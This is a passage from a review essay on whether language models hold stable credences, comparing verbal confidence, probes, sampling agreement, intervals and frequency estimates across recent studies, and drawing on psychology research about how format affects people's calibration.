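| Label | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
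| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Using the models' overall accuracy, 28%, as the confidence on every question would give an average squared error of 0.202. The labels reduce that error by about 15%, the probe by 25% and sampling agreement by 28%. The labels still have the best calibration, because they stayed close to the average after statistical adjustment. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, they never corresponded to a confidence above 50%.

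The samples and activations therefore contained information about correctness that the labels left out, as one would expect if the models reported their confidence badly. But this information may not be a credence. On average, the probes became useful after about 7% of a model's layers for factual questions and about 28% for reasoning questions. In nine of eleven factual cases, a classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe did at that early point. The early signal may therefore reflect the question's topic rather than anything the model has worked out about its own knowledge. The difference in depth is also uncertain, because the planned test supported it only marginally and the stronger evidence came from a follow-up that the researchers designed after seeing the first results.

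Ghosh and colleagues subtracted sampling agreement from the adjusted label confidence to see whether some feature of the questions explained the disagreements, as defenders of a single credence might hope. The difference did not depend on the length of the question, or on whether it contained a year, other digits or several named entities.

### How much the low correlations show

Of the 15,000 numbers the models gave, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Because the numbers vary so little, the two low correlations that involve them are weak evidence against a stable credence. The correlation between labels and choices doesn't have this problem, but it is also low, at 0.247.

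The choice format has a different limitation, which is that it sorts questions into only two groups and so can't agree perfectly with a finer ranking. If a model passes on the 27% of questions where its credence is lowest, and another format ranks every question correctly by credence, the rank correlation between the two formats would be 0.77 even without noise. If the other format also had only two levels, with 12.5% of the questions in the lower one, the correlation could not exceed 0.62. A threshold of 0.60 is therefore very hard to reach when comparing numbers with choices. This limit alone doesn't explain why the correlation between labels and choices is as low as 0.247, but random error would lower the correlation further, as Spearman's formula implies.

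Pooling the models can also distort a correlation. Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions and pass only when they are doubtful. The first states 90 on its 10 doubtful questions and 92 on the rest. The second states 98 on its 60 doubtful questions and 100 on the rest. Each model passes on exactly the questions where it states its lower number, but across all 200 questions the rank correlation between stated confidence and choosing to answer is about −0.17, because the model that states higher numbers also passes more often.

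Pooling can also create agreement. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted the models' stated confidence separately for each combination of model and question set, the pooled correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.086 to 0.83. They attribute the rise mostly to some combinations being harder than others. To learn whether a model has a stable credence, researchers need the correlation within that model, preferably within one set of questions.

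The choice of models limits how far the result extends. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and even the largest version in the study is tiny by current standards. A fifth of the numbers came from the base model, which used almost only two of the five labels, "certain" and "no idea". Its answers may reflect difficulty following the request rather than unstable beliefs.

When points were at stake, the models passed on 26.8% (about 3,500) of the answers they rated at 90 or higher. At a probability of 90%, answering earns 0.7 points on average and passing earns nothing. Passing would make sense only if a wrong answer lost at least 9 points instead of 2. This conflict between ratings and choices is harder to explain away because it doesn't depend on a correlation, and pooling can't create it, since each case involves a single model and a single question. Having only two options doesn't explain it either,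 because a credence of 90% clearly favours one of them.

A ceiling offers a partial explanation. If a model states 90 or more even when its credence is 0.5, the pass is sensible and the number is wrong. These models were wrong so often that passing would often have been the better choice. But this explanation implies that passes should be more common where the stated numbers are lower, and the pooled data show no sign of that. The mention of a penalty might also trigger passes however likely the answer is to be right. If the models would have got most of the passed questions wrong, the choice to pass reflects something like a credence that the stated number doesn't reflect, but if they would have done as well on those questions as on the others, passing looks more like a habitual response to the mention of a penalty.

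### Changing the number scale

Stated confidence also crowds near 100 in larger models. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six of them, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, arithmetic problems and common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its answers. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those.

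The researchers then varied only the scale in the request, always defining the lowest number as "no confidence at all" and the highest as "absolute certainty". They judged the results partly by meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime"), a measure from perception research. Suppose someone sees two faint lights, says which is brighter and then rates their confidence. d′ measures how well the person can tell the lights apart. Meta-d′ measures how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, expressed as the d′ that an ideal observer would need to achieve the same separation. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives metacognitive efficiency. An efficiency of 1 means the person's confidence reflects all the information behind their answers, and 0 means it carries no information about whether they are right.

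Efficiency, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, was higher on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100 in all six models and in a seventh, smaller one. It rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama 4 Maverick. A scale from 0 to 5 did worse than either. However, Dai and Wang calculated both d′ and meta-d′ from the confidence scores, whereas d′ normally measures performance on the task itself. Efficiency here is therefore better read as another measure of discrimination than as the share of a model's knowledge that its stated confidence reflects. Calibration also improved on the 0 to 20 scale, with GPT-5.2's error falling from 0.08 to 0.05.

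Other changes had larger effects. On a scale from 60 to 100, a model with a credence of 0.5 should say 80, but the models' answers stayed close to 100. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's answers covered about 8 points on the usual scale and about 1 point on this one. GPT-5.2's efficiency fell from 0.92 to 0.69. With a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's answers were still multiples of five. With a scale from 3 to 38, GPT-5.2 gave a number clearly outside the range on 9% of questions and Qwen3-30B on 21%.

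These results show that a model's preference for particular numbers strongly affects its stated confidence. In two open models, Dai and Wang found the same preference in the token probabilities. Multiples of five received more than 92% of the probability among the leading candidates for the next token on the 0 to 100 scale, but less than 70% on the 0 to 20 scale.

A model can have a habit of reporting certain numbers and still have a stable credence. If it rounds its credences to a few preferred numbers, a scale with more suitable numbers will preserve more of their order. Rounding could not explain why a model would repeatedly report more confidence on one question than another under one scale, and less under a different scale. This study can't reveal such reversals because it compares each scale's average performance.

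### Rewording the request

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, came closer to tracking individual questions. They tested 11 models, mostly open ones with between 7 and 123 billion parameters, on short factual questions. In one experiment they reworded the instruction to answer the question but kept the request for confidence the same. In another they used seven different requests for confidence. Three asked for a probability, each on a different scale (0 to 1, 0% to 100%, or 0 to 10). Two replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". The last two offered 13 phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", one as a plain list and the other as lettered options.

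For each question, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the model's confidence across the prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.014 when they reworded the instruction to answer and 0.087, about six times as much, when they changed the request for confidence. So a model's confidence usually varied by several percentage points rather than tens, although the 0.087 figure includes the effect of converting phrases to numbers.

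Averages can hide large failures on individual questions. In an example from Xia and colleagues, a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model gave the same answer to a trivia question about titanium under ten versions of the instruction, but stated 100% confidence under five versions and 0% under the other five. The request for confidence was the same each time, so no plausible way of reporting a single credence would produce both figures. The model may have misunderstood the request half the time, or the small changes earlier in the conversation may have changed its judgement.

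Larger models ranked questions by confidence in a similar order when the numerical scale or the key word changed. Models with up to 32 billion parameters had more difficulty, especially with lettered phrases. Switching from numbers to phrases also affected the results more than changing the scale or replacing "probability" with "certainty". The advantage of larger models fits the idea that some format dependence is a failure to follow instructions, which goes away as models improve. But across all the methods of measuring confidence that the researchers tried, the trend with size was mild and often inconsistent between model families.

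Steady confidence establishes a credence only if the number also changes when the proposition does, since a model that always wrote 95 would be steady too. Xia and colleagues tested this by sampling ten answers to each question and comparing the confidence a model gave to answers with different meanings. When one answer was right and the other wrong, stated confidence differed by only about 9 points beyond the normal variation among equivalent answers. The difference was about 35 points for P(True), which they took from the probability of the token "True".

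Stated confidence may therefore seem stable largely because the model responds to the question as a whole and hardly distinguishes between the possible answers. If a model gives 90% to the canal opening in 1893 and 85% to its opening in 1882, those numbers would not become credences in the two dates just because the model repeated them when asked in five other ways. The token probabilities are more promising here, but they were somewhat less steady when the researchers reworded the instruction to answer.

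### Whether the answer is the model's own

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tests whether stated confidence depends on who appears to have given an answer when the question, answer and scale stay the same. Using six open models and multiple-choice questions, the researchers put each of the four options in turn into the conversation, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They then asked the model how likely that option was to be right. The model had not chosen the option in either case.

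On average, confidence was higher for the model's own options by 16 points for P(True), 18 points for percentages and 27 points for phrases from "very low" to "very high". The gap varied widely between models. For percentages, it was less than 2 points in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 35 points in Qwen3-30B. GPT-5.2 had gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points for the three methods. The gap also appeared in arithmetic problems and in questions without listed options.

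This shift is larger than most rewordings produce, and it runs against models' well-known tendency to agree with users. The two prompts differed slightly, in that one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", but that difference seems small compared with gaps of this size.

Whether the effect counts against a stable credence depends on whether the fact that a model gave an answer is evidence that the answer is correct. Suppose a model knows that it gets 80% of such questions right. If it sees that it answered B, it has good reason to think B is correct. If it sees in a separate conversation that it answered C, it has equally good reason to think C is correct. Across four conversations, it could then give 80% to each of the four options, for a total of 320%, without contradicting itself in any of them. The actual totals for answers presented as the model's own averaged between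 198% and 315%, depending on the method.

This defence is limited because the question and all four options are still in the model's context, so it can work out the answer again. The better it can do that, the less its earlier reply should add. The totals for options that came from the user also exceeded 100% on average, with averages between 135% and 243%, so the defence would have to assume that the model treats the user's suggestion as evidence too. A cleaner experiment would be to tell the model that a researcher had chosen the option at random. If the gap remained, the model would be responding to the position of the text in the conversation, which has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

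### Disagreement about words and disagreement about likelihood

Researchers have to ask how the model interprets a word such as "likely", apart from any particular claim, to find out how much of the gap between that word and a stated 95 comes from the word itself.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions, such as "improbable" and "almost certain", into numbers from 0 to 100. They compared the results with a summary of 20 older studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do and gave most of them similar values. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people, who disagree widely about it. The models' values for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96, which is closer than people's total of 85 to the 100 one would expect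 of opposites.

The researchers also gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and asked in a new conversation what number that word represented. A model that always returned 50 would be off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, but the small GPT-5.4 nano was off by 27 and Llama 3 8B by 28. The results for Mistral 7B were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

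For the best models, vocabulary accounts for a gap of around five points between a word and a number, but not for one of 20 or 30 points. For small models, vocabulary alone could account for a gap of any size, which is another reason to be cautious about the low correlation between numbers and labels in Qwen2.5.

Asking a model what number a word stands for can help separate differences in word meaning from differences in confidence. Suppose a model gives 95 as its confidence in the canal date in one conversation and answers "likely" in another. A researcher who translates "likely" as 66, a typical value for people, finds a gap of 29 points. If the same model, asked about the word alone, answers that "likely" means 75, then 9 of those points come from the translation and 20 from a difference in stated confidence about the date. Only the 20 points bear on whether the model has a stable credence.

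A model's translation of words into numbers can go wrong when the request changes. When Petridis and colleagues asked for a short explanation with each number, most models became more consistent, but GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave "impossible" a probability of 50% or 90%. Another model gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing. In a format experiment, both mistakes would look like unstable confidence, even though neither concerns how likely an event is.

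Researchers can also hold the likelihood fixed and vary other parts of the prompt. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of simulated predictions and asked them to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was. The predictions concerned floods, cancer, allergic reactions to drugs, gambling, restaurants or trips to see the aurora. The models mostly picked the same phrase when given the same prompt again, but they sometimes used a stronger phrase for a lower probability than for a higher one. Changing only the topic could also change the phrase. Telling the models the most likely value, so that they did not have to work it out, reduced the effect of the topic but did not fix the mismatch between phrases and probabilities.

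These errors arise when the model puts a probability into words. They can't come from an unstable opinion about floods or cancer, because the prompt supplied the probability. A model could therefore have stable credences and still choose "likely" for one subject and "very likely" for another at the same level of confidence.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model uses a word unusually when its estimate is wrong. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, gave each of GPT-4o's uncertainty expressions the value that best predicted whether its answers were right. On a set of science questions, "very likely" got a value of 0.355, while people rated it 0.853, and "almost certain" got 0.677, while people rated it 0.92. Duan and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how models and people use the words.

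But the fitted values combine the meaning of a word with the accuracy of the judgement it expresses. If a person says "very likely" about 100 claims and only 36 are true, we would normally conclude that the person is overconfident, not that "very likely" means 36% to them. The clearest example is "likely", which got a fitted value of zero, compared with 0.655 for people. Zero isn't a plausible meaning for the word. The fitted values are useful for predicting errors, and on one set of arithmetic problems they raised GPT-4o's AUROC from 0.41, which is worse than chance, to about 0.6. But they don't measure what the model would say the words mean, or whether its credence changes when it has to answer with a number instead.

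## Experiments with intervals, frequencies and repeated sampling

A model can rate its confidence that the canal opened in 1893 without assessing any other year. To give a 90% range for the opening date, it also needs some estimate of how likely the neighbouring years are. Intervals therefore test whether a model has credences across the range of possible answers, and most models do badly on them.

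### Intervals that are too narrow

*LLMs are Overconfident* introduced FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from Science Olympiad, a school competition. An example is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10^13). The main tests used 500 questions and small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The models gave the lowest and highest plausible powers of ten, at confidence levels from 90% to 99.8%. On average, intervals meant to contain the truth 99% of the time did so only 65% of the time.

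The researchers also built intervals for GPT-4o mini without asking the model for them. They had it answer with a single whole number, read the probabilities of the possible first tokens, and collected the most probable numbers until their combined probability reached the required level.

| Requested level | Truth inside the written interval | Truth inside the interval from token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
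| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The coverage of the written intervals barely changes with the requested confidence level. To explain this, the researchers propose that the model has a full distribution of belief about the answer but has access to only a slice of it on each run. The slice contains a fixed share of the total probability, β, and its position varies at random. The model treats this slice as the whole distribution. If β is 0.65, a 90% interval contains 0.90 × 0.65, or 58.5%, of the full distribution, and a 99% interval contains 64%. Coverage could not exceed 65% at any requested level.

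These predictions are close to the measured figures, but each figure has a margin of error of about four points. A model that always wrote an interval of its usual width, whatever level was requested, would fit about as well. The slice theory makes a more distinctive prediction. If a researcher asks for a 90% interval many times, then takes the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends, the result should be the correct 90% interval. The paper proves that this follows from the theory but doesn't test it on a model.

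The theory assumes that the model has a stable credence and attributes narrow intervals to the procedure for turning that credence into an interval. The researchers want the underlying distribution to be the same on every run because otherwise someone could defend any narrow interval as an honest report of what the model believed on that run. So if they are right, narrow intervals are not evidence against a stable credence.

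The token probabilities give this view some support. GPT-4o mini's intervals came much closer to the target when the researchers built them from its token probabilities, so the model had information about the spread of possible answers that its written intervals left out. Errors in the answer key can't explain much of the shortfall, since the wider intervals contained 90% of the same answers. But the comparison changes more than the format, because the prompt for written intervals allowed brief reasoning, while the token probabilities came from the start of the reply. The paper suggests that reasoning narrows the range, because once a model has written down one set of assumptions, it answers as if they were true. If so, the credence itself may have changed during the run.

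The problem also appears in models other than FermiEval's, which are small and old. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models for 95% intervals on population statistics such as rates of illness. The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model, and more reasoning did not always help.

Conformal prediction corrected coverage in both studies. In FermiEval, this meant measuring how far the true answers fell outside the model's intervals on 500 other questions, then widening every new interval by enough to reach the target coverage. The method works even if the model chose its original intervals at random, so its success provides no evidence about the model's credences.

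Intervals that widen on questions where the model's estimates are worse would be a better sign of a credence. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, examines whether intervals widen in this way. Researchers could also show a model its own 90% interval and ask how likely the interval is to contain the truth, as psychologists have done with people. An answer of 60% would suggest that the model had a reasonable credence but a poor method of producing intervals.

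### Several estimates at once

A researcher can also ask for the spread directly, as a list of weighted estimates. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared this with asking for a single figure. The main experiment tested five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and ran one of the five at two levels of reasoning. In the weighted format, a model gave five estimates with weights that added up to 1, and Jhang took the weighted average.

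In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol read about Tomasz, a keen hiker who records the birds he sees. It then estimated the probability that he both drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Asked for one figure, it gave 2%. In a separate call, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Their weighted average is 1.925%, very close to its single answer.

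Jhang fixed 45 tests in advance, some comparing the formats and others covering only single estimates. Eleven confirmed an effect, but only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as worth caring about. In that test, gpt-oss-120b was told that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Its weighted averages were about 11 points further from 100% than its single figures. A ceiling could cause this, because no estimate can exceed 100%, so any spread pulls the average down. But Claude Sonnet 5.5's weighted averages were about 4 points closer to 100% than its single figures in the same test, so the ceiling can't fully explain the results.

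A follow-up experiment with four models, including one from the main experiment, used problems that have a correct probability. Some required combining a base rate with the result of an imperfect test. Others gave the success rates of two groups and asked for the overall rate, and an alternative version gave the equivalent failure rates instead. The table shows average errors in percentage points, and the last column shows how much answers to the two versions differed.

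| Request | Error, base-rate problems | Error, two-group problems | Gap between equivalent versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| One estimate, after step-by-step arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Five estimates, no weights | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Five weighted estimates | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for weights raised the error on base-rate problems by 2.75 points because it changed the estimates themselves. When Jhang gave the same five estimates equal weight, the error changed by only about 0.05 points, so the weighting had little effect on the average. The format seems to affect how the language model works out its answer, which doesn't fit well with a measurement model in which the format only changes how a finished credence is reported.

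The arithmetic results support the same conclusion. The 9-point gap between two descriptions of the same facts, which looks like an unstable credence, vanished when the models worked through the problem step by step. One would expect this if the models had the relevant information all along and processed it differently under each description. The result may not extend to the Corinth Canal question, because a model has to recall the canal's opening year rather than calculate it.

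### How many out of ten

Few researchers have asked models to state their confidence as a frequency. The closest study, *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), tested three models from 2024 on multiple-choice science questions. In one format, the models gave a confidence with each answer. In another, they answered ten questions and then estimated how many they had got right. In a third, they estimated how many of the ten they could get right and answered the questions separately.

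If a model has a credence in each of its ten answers, its expected number of correct answers is the sum of those credences, even if the answers depend on one another. A model with 90% credence in each answer should estimate that nine are right, so an estimate of six would conflict with its individual ratings. People are often inconsistent in this way too, and tend to look less overconfident when they estimate a count.

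The table gives calibration errors, in percentage points, for the expert-level chemistry questions.

| Model | Confidence in each answer | Count after answering | Count without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.5 | 30.6 | 16.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.8 | 52.8 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 50.7 | 47.2 | 22.2 |

GPT-4o got between 35% and 39% of these questions right. If all of its error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 84% when it rated each answer, 70% when it counted afterwards and 54% when it counted without answering. A single set of accurately reported credences can't produce the drop from 84% to 70%. But switching from ratings to a count made little difference for the other two models, so the frequency format doesn't have a consistent effect of its own.

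Estimating the count separately from answering made a large difference in all three models. But a model that hasn't yet answered has less information, and the question is about its general ability rather than ten particular answers. The separate count was also worse on high-school biology, where the models got roughly nine in ten right and Llama's calibration error rose from 2.1 to 10.3. The format may simply lower models' estimates, which helps on hard questions and hurts on easy ones.

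### From repeated answers to a number

Repeated sampling does not ask the model to state its confidence. Suppose the 20 answers to the canal question are 1893 in 13 runs, 1882 in four and 1897 in three. Sampling agreement is the share of answers in the largest matching group, here 13/20 or 0.65, regardless of how the other seven are split.

Semantic entropy uses all the groups. As Wang and Zhang describe it, a second model first checks every pair of answers and puts two in the same group only if each implies the other. "1893" implies "in the 1890s", but not the other way round, so those answers stay apart. The researcher then works out each group's share of the answers, p, and calculates:

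semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

For shares of 0.65, 0.20 and 0.15, the entropy is about 0.89 (the sum of terms that round to 0.28, 0.32 and 0.28). If the seven other answers had all been 1882, the entropy would have been 0.65 and the agreement would have stayed at 0.65, but the match is a coincidence. Entropy is zero when all 20 answers agree and about 3.0 when they all differ. It describes uncertainty about the question rather than confidence in one answer. It is therefore not a probability, and researchers must convert it before they can check its calibration.

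Both measures depend on temperature. Keeling and Street give the formula, which amounts to raising each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20 at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of about 0.94 and 0.06 at 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at 2. The same model could therefore appear 94%, 80% or 67% confident in the first answer.

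Temperature changes the probabilities of answers, but it can change which question looks more certain only if a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose the probabilities for question X are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, while question Y has one answer at 0.45 and eleven at 0.05 each. At a temperature of 1, the leading answer to X is more probable than the leading answer to Y. At 0.5, the leading answer to X has a probability of about 0.51, compared with 0.88 for Y. A sampling setting can therefore produce a repeatable reversal, which would otherwise be some of the better evidence against a single credence.

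One reply is to sample at a temperature of 1, as Keeling and Street suggest, since that is the setting at which models learn to predict text. This makes sense for a base model, which is trained to match the probabilities of the next token. Even then, the probabilities are for what a writer would put. If a third of web pages gave the wrong year for the canal, a good predictor of web pages would give that year a third of the time, however much evidence it had for 1893.

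Post-training weakens the reply further. When developers reward a model for correct answers, they push it towards giving its most likely answer in every run, however unsure it is, so the original link between its probabilities and the training data no longer holds. Developers also recommend different temperatures for different finished models. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, followed these recommendations, sampling gpt-oss-20b at a temperature of 1 but Qwen3-30B and a small DeepSeek model at 0.6. The recommended temperatures are meant to produce good output, and there is no reason to expect them to reveal credences.

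### Sampling agreement beside stated confidence

Studies that collect both measures mostly compare how well each predicts correct answers. In *Methods to Estimate Large Language Model Confidence* (2023), agreement was the better predictor for GPT-4 on clinical cases, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.71. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a small advantage for agreement in GPT-4.1 mini on hard science questions, but with only 50 questions the difference could easily be due to chance.

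Del and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on three open reasoning models and 17 tasks. They averaged the stated confidence over the runs that gave the most common answer, and also tried a simple average of stated confidence and agreement. The table shows AUROC.

| Subject | Stated confidence, 1 run | Stated confidence, 8 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Both, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
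| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Two runs with both measures beat eight runs with either one alone. If the measures differed only through random error, averaging eight stated confidences should have removed much of that error and left little for agreement to add. So each measure seems to contain information the other systematically leaves out. They may measure different things, or they may reflect one credence through reporting habits that vary from question to question. AUROC can't distinguish these possibilities because it compares each measure with the truth, not with the other. Comparing the two directly can also mislead. Ghosh and colleagues found that most of the apparent conflicts between labels and agreement came from dividing both at 50%.

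If stated confidence leaves out information that sampling reveals, a model might learn to include it. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small model that stated near-maximum confidence on 98% of trivia questions. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions, counted the correct ones, and trained the model to state a matching confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

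The preregistered version failed, with the model's AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509. It used only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so almost every target was high and the model had no examples of low confidence to learn from. After seeing this failure, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. A control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at chance. The successful model almost always stated either 5% or 95% confidence. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. Its accuracy on trivia questions also fell by 7.5 points.

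Despite the title, the model did not learn to report its sampling agreement. Its training targets depended on how many samples were correct, which can't be counted without the answer key. If the model gave the same wrong year ten times, its agreement would be 1 but its target would be 5%. Cacioli's result shows that training can make a small model's stated confidence much more informative about its accuracy. It doesn't show that the new numbers reflect a credence the model already had, since the model may have learned which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

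### Uncertainty about the world or variation in output

A model can give different answers without being uncertain. If asked to name a prime number below ten, it might say 2, 3, 5 or 7 equally often, giving an agreement of 0.25, while being certain that all four are prime. A model can also repeat the same answer when it has good reason for doubt. Del and colleagues found that agreement was a weaker guide in gpt-oss-20b when the model reasoned at length than when it answered more directly. They suggest that a reasoning model may consider and reject alternatives within a single run, so less of its uncertainty shows up as differences between runs.

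*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) used a probe to predict the spread of a model's numerical answers from its activations. The predicted intervals contained close to the intended share of the model's answers. But the study compared the intervals with the model's outputs, not with the true values, and a probe could predict the spread of those outputs perfectly even if they were unrelated to the truth. Evidence that a model represents the variation in its own answers therefore doesn't settle whether it has stable credences.

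*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) measured a model's confidence by asking it 20 times whether it could answer a question and taking the share of "yes" replies. On all but one benchmark, the average of single judgements from many models predicted that model's success better than its own 20 replies did. An average over many models has less noise, so this doesn't prove that a model lacks information about itself, but the share of "yes" replies may largely reflect how hard a question looks to any model.

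Changing the evidence would be a more direct test. If sampling agreement measures uncertainty about the canal, it should rise when the model reads a reliable account of the opening and fall when the model reads an equally reliable account that gives another year. A passage of similar length about something else should have little effect. If it changed agreement as much as the relevant passages did, the variation would have little to do with the canal.

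## Experiments on how format changes people's confidence

People's stated confidence also depends on how a researcher asks for it, and psychologists have long studied this effect. Their experiments bear on whether format dependence shows that a model lacks credences, because most of us assume that people have degrees of belief.

### Choices, full scales and intervals

Psychologists usually measure overconfidence as average confidence minus the percentage of answers that are right. Someone who is 80% confident on average and right 70% of the time is overconfident by ten points. In the half-range format, a person picks one of two answers, such as whether Burma has more or fewer than 10 million inhabitants, and states their confidence in it, from 50% to 100%. In the full-range format, the person just gives the probability, from 0% to 100%, that Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants. In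 interval production, the person gives a range that should contain Burma's population with a set probability, such as 90%.

Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, summarise earlier results, including those of Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) and Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999). Overconfidence is close to zero in the half-range format, slight in the full-range format and extreme in interval production. In the experiments by Klayman and colleagues, people's 90% intervals contained fewer than 45% of the true values. Even when people say they are 100% certain of a range, it often contains the true value only about 40% of the time.

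Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, compared three ways of asking people for nearly the same interval: as a range, with separate questions for the low and high ends, and with those two questions plus one for a middle estimate. People showed very different amounts of overconfidence depending on the method.

These comparisons change the proposition as well as the format, which makes them weaker evidence about format alone. A question about whether Burma has more than 10 million inhabitants concerns one side of a threshold, whereas an interval has two ends. Hansson and colleagues removed this difference by comparing interval production with interval assessment, in which the researcher supplies the range and the person judges how likely it is to contain the truth. Someone with a fixed distribution of belief about Burma's population could use it to answer both questions.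 If they think there is a 50% chance that the population is between 25 and 60 million, they should give that range when asked for a 50% interval, and give 50% when shown that range.

### The naive sampling model

Hansson and colleagues explain the difference between the two formats with a model in which people who don't know a figure, such as Burma's population, reason from a few examples they remember.

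1. They recall a relevant fact, such as that Burma is in Asia, which makes other Asian countries a natural comparison.
2. They bring to mind a few Asian countries whose populations they know, perhaps four.
3. They treat those four as if they accurately represented all the others, and turn them directly into an answer.

The last step is the naive one, but it does little harm in interval assessment. If one of the four countries has between 25 and 60 million people, the person says there is a 25% chance that Burma does too. The answer is rough, since four countries can only yield 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. But the share in a random sample matches the true share on average, so the errors mostly cancel out over many questions. A slight overconfidence remains because the country being asked about is never among the remembered ones.

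The same step does much more harm in interval production. Suppose someone estimating Burma's population remembers three other Asian countries and gives the smallest and largest of their populations as a 100% interval. If the three came to mind at random, Burma is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth in population among the four countries. It falls outside the interval if it ranks first or fourth, which happens half the time. With n remembered countries, the interval has an (n − 1)/(n + 1) chance of containing the truth, or 60% for four countries and 75% for seven.

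A 50% interval based on four remembered countries contains fewer than half of the values, for two reasons. Small samples tend to be less spread out than the populations they come from, and Hansson and colleagues calculate that this alone reduces the share of values inside the interval from 50% to 39%, if values follow a bell curve. The interval is also usually off-centre, because the average of the four countries differs from the average of all countries, and this lowers the share further, to 34%. The person can't detect either problem from the four numbers, so they don't correct for them.

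On this account, people can be badly overconfident in one format and nearly unbiased in another without any bias in what they know or how they recall it. But this explanation requires people to draw a fresh sample for each question. Someone who used the same four countries to produce a 50% interval and then to assess it would answer 50% again. So in this model, people have a stable store of facts about countries, but the probability they reach depends on which facts come to mind.

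### The experiment on country populations

Hansson and colleagues first simulated the model with 188 countries from a United Nations database. The program picked a country, drew between three and seven others from the same continent, and used them to build 50%, 75% and 100% intervals. It then drew a fresh sample to estimate the probability that each interval contained the true value. Across two million runs, the intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have, but the estimated probabilities were quite close to the actual proportions of intervals that did.

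They then gave the same task to 40 undergraduates. Twenty of them each produced 120 intervals, 40 at each of the three confidence levels. Each of the other 20 assessed one producer's 120 intervals, in random order and without knowing the intended levels. The assessors were significantly less overconfident than the producers (p = 0.004). Both groups dealt with the same intervals, so the difference came entirely from their confidence. The producers had intended an average of 75%, and the assessors' average was lower.

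The assessors had just judged 120 intervals more cautiously, but when they produced their own intervals for the same countries, they were about as overconfident as the producers. Both groups gave wider intervals when asked for a higher confidence level, and these contained the truth more often, whereas the coverage of GPT-4o mini's written intervals had barely changed with the level.

The assessors were still overconfident by about ten points, whereas the model's simulation predicted almost no overconfidence. Hansson and colleagues suggest that the two groups tended to recall the same countries, which would make their answers more alike. This explanation is plausible, but it adds an adjustable quantity to the model, which could then fit anything from no format effect to a very large one. The assessors also judged other people's intervals, so the experiment doesn't show directly that someone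 would reject a range they had just given.

### A wider sampling model

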